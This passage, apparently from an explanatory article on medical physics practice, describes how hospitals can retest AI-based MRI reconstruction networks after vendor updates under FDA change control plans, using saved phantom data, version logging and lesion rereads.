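Physicists already retest MRI scanners after major upgrades, but a new version of the network may arrive in a routine update. In August 2025, the FDA published final guidance on predetermined change control plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled*. Once the FDA has authorized such a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. The hospital's contract should therefore require notice of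 every change to the network, and the hospital should record the network version with each scan.

For each new version, the physicist reruns the saved phantom and patient data and compares the images with the old ones. With the same data and settings, an unchanged network should give the same image apart from rounding errors, unless the method uses random numbers. If the images differ, the radiologists reread the 40 lesions and the physicist asks the vendor whether the training noise range has changed. If it has, the alarm limits may need to change too.

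Saved data can't reveal a change in the scanner, so the physicist also has to scan the phantom again after a coil replacement or a change to the receiver software. If the hospital uses a second product such as SwiftMR, it needs to retest that product when the scanner's own network changes, because the product's input will have changed.
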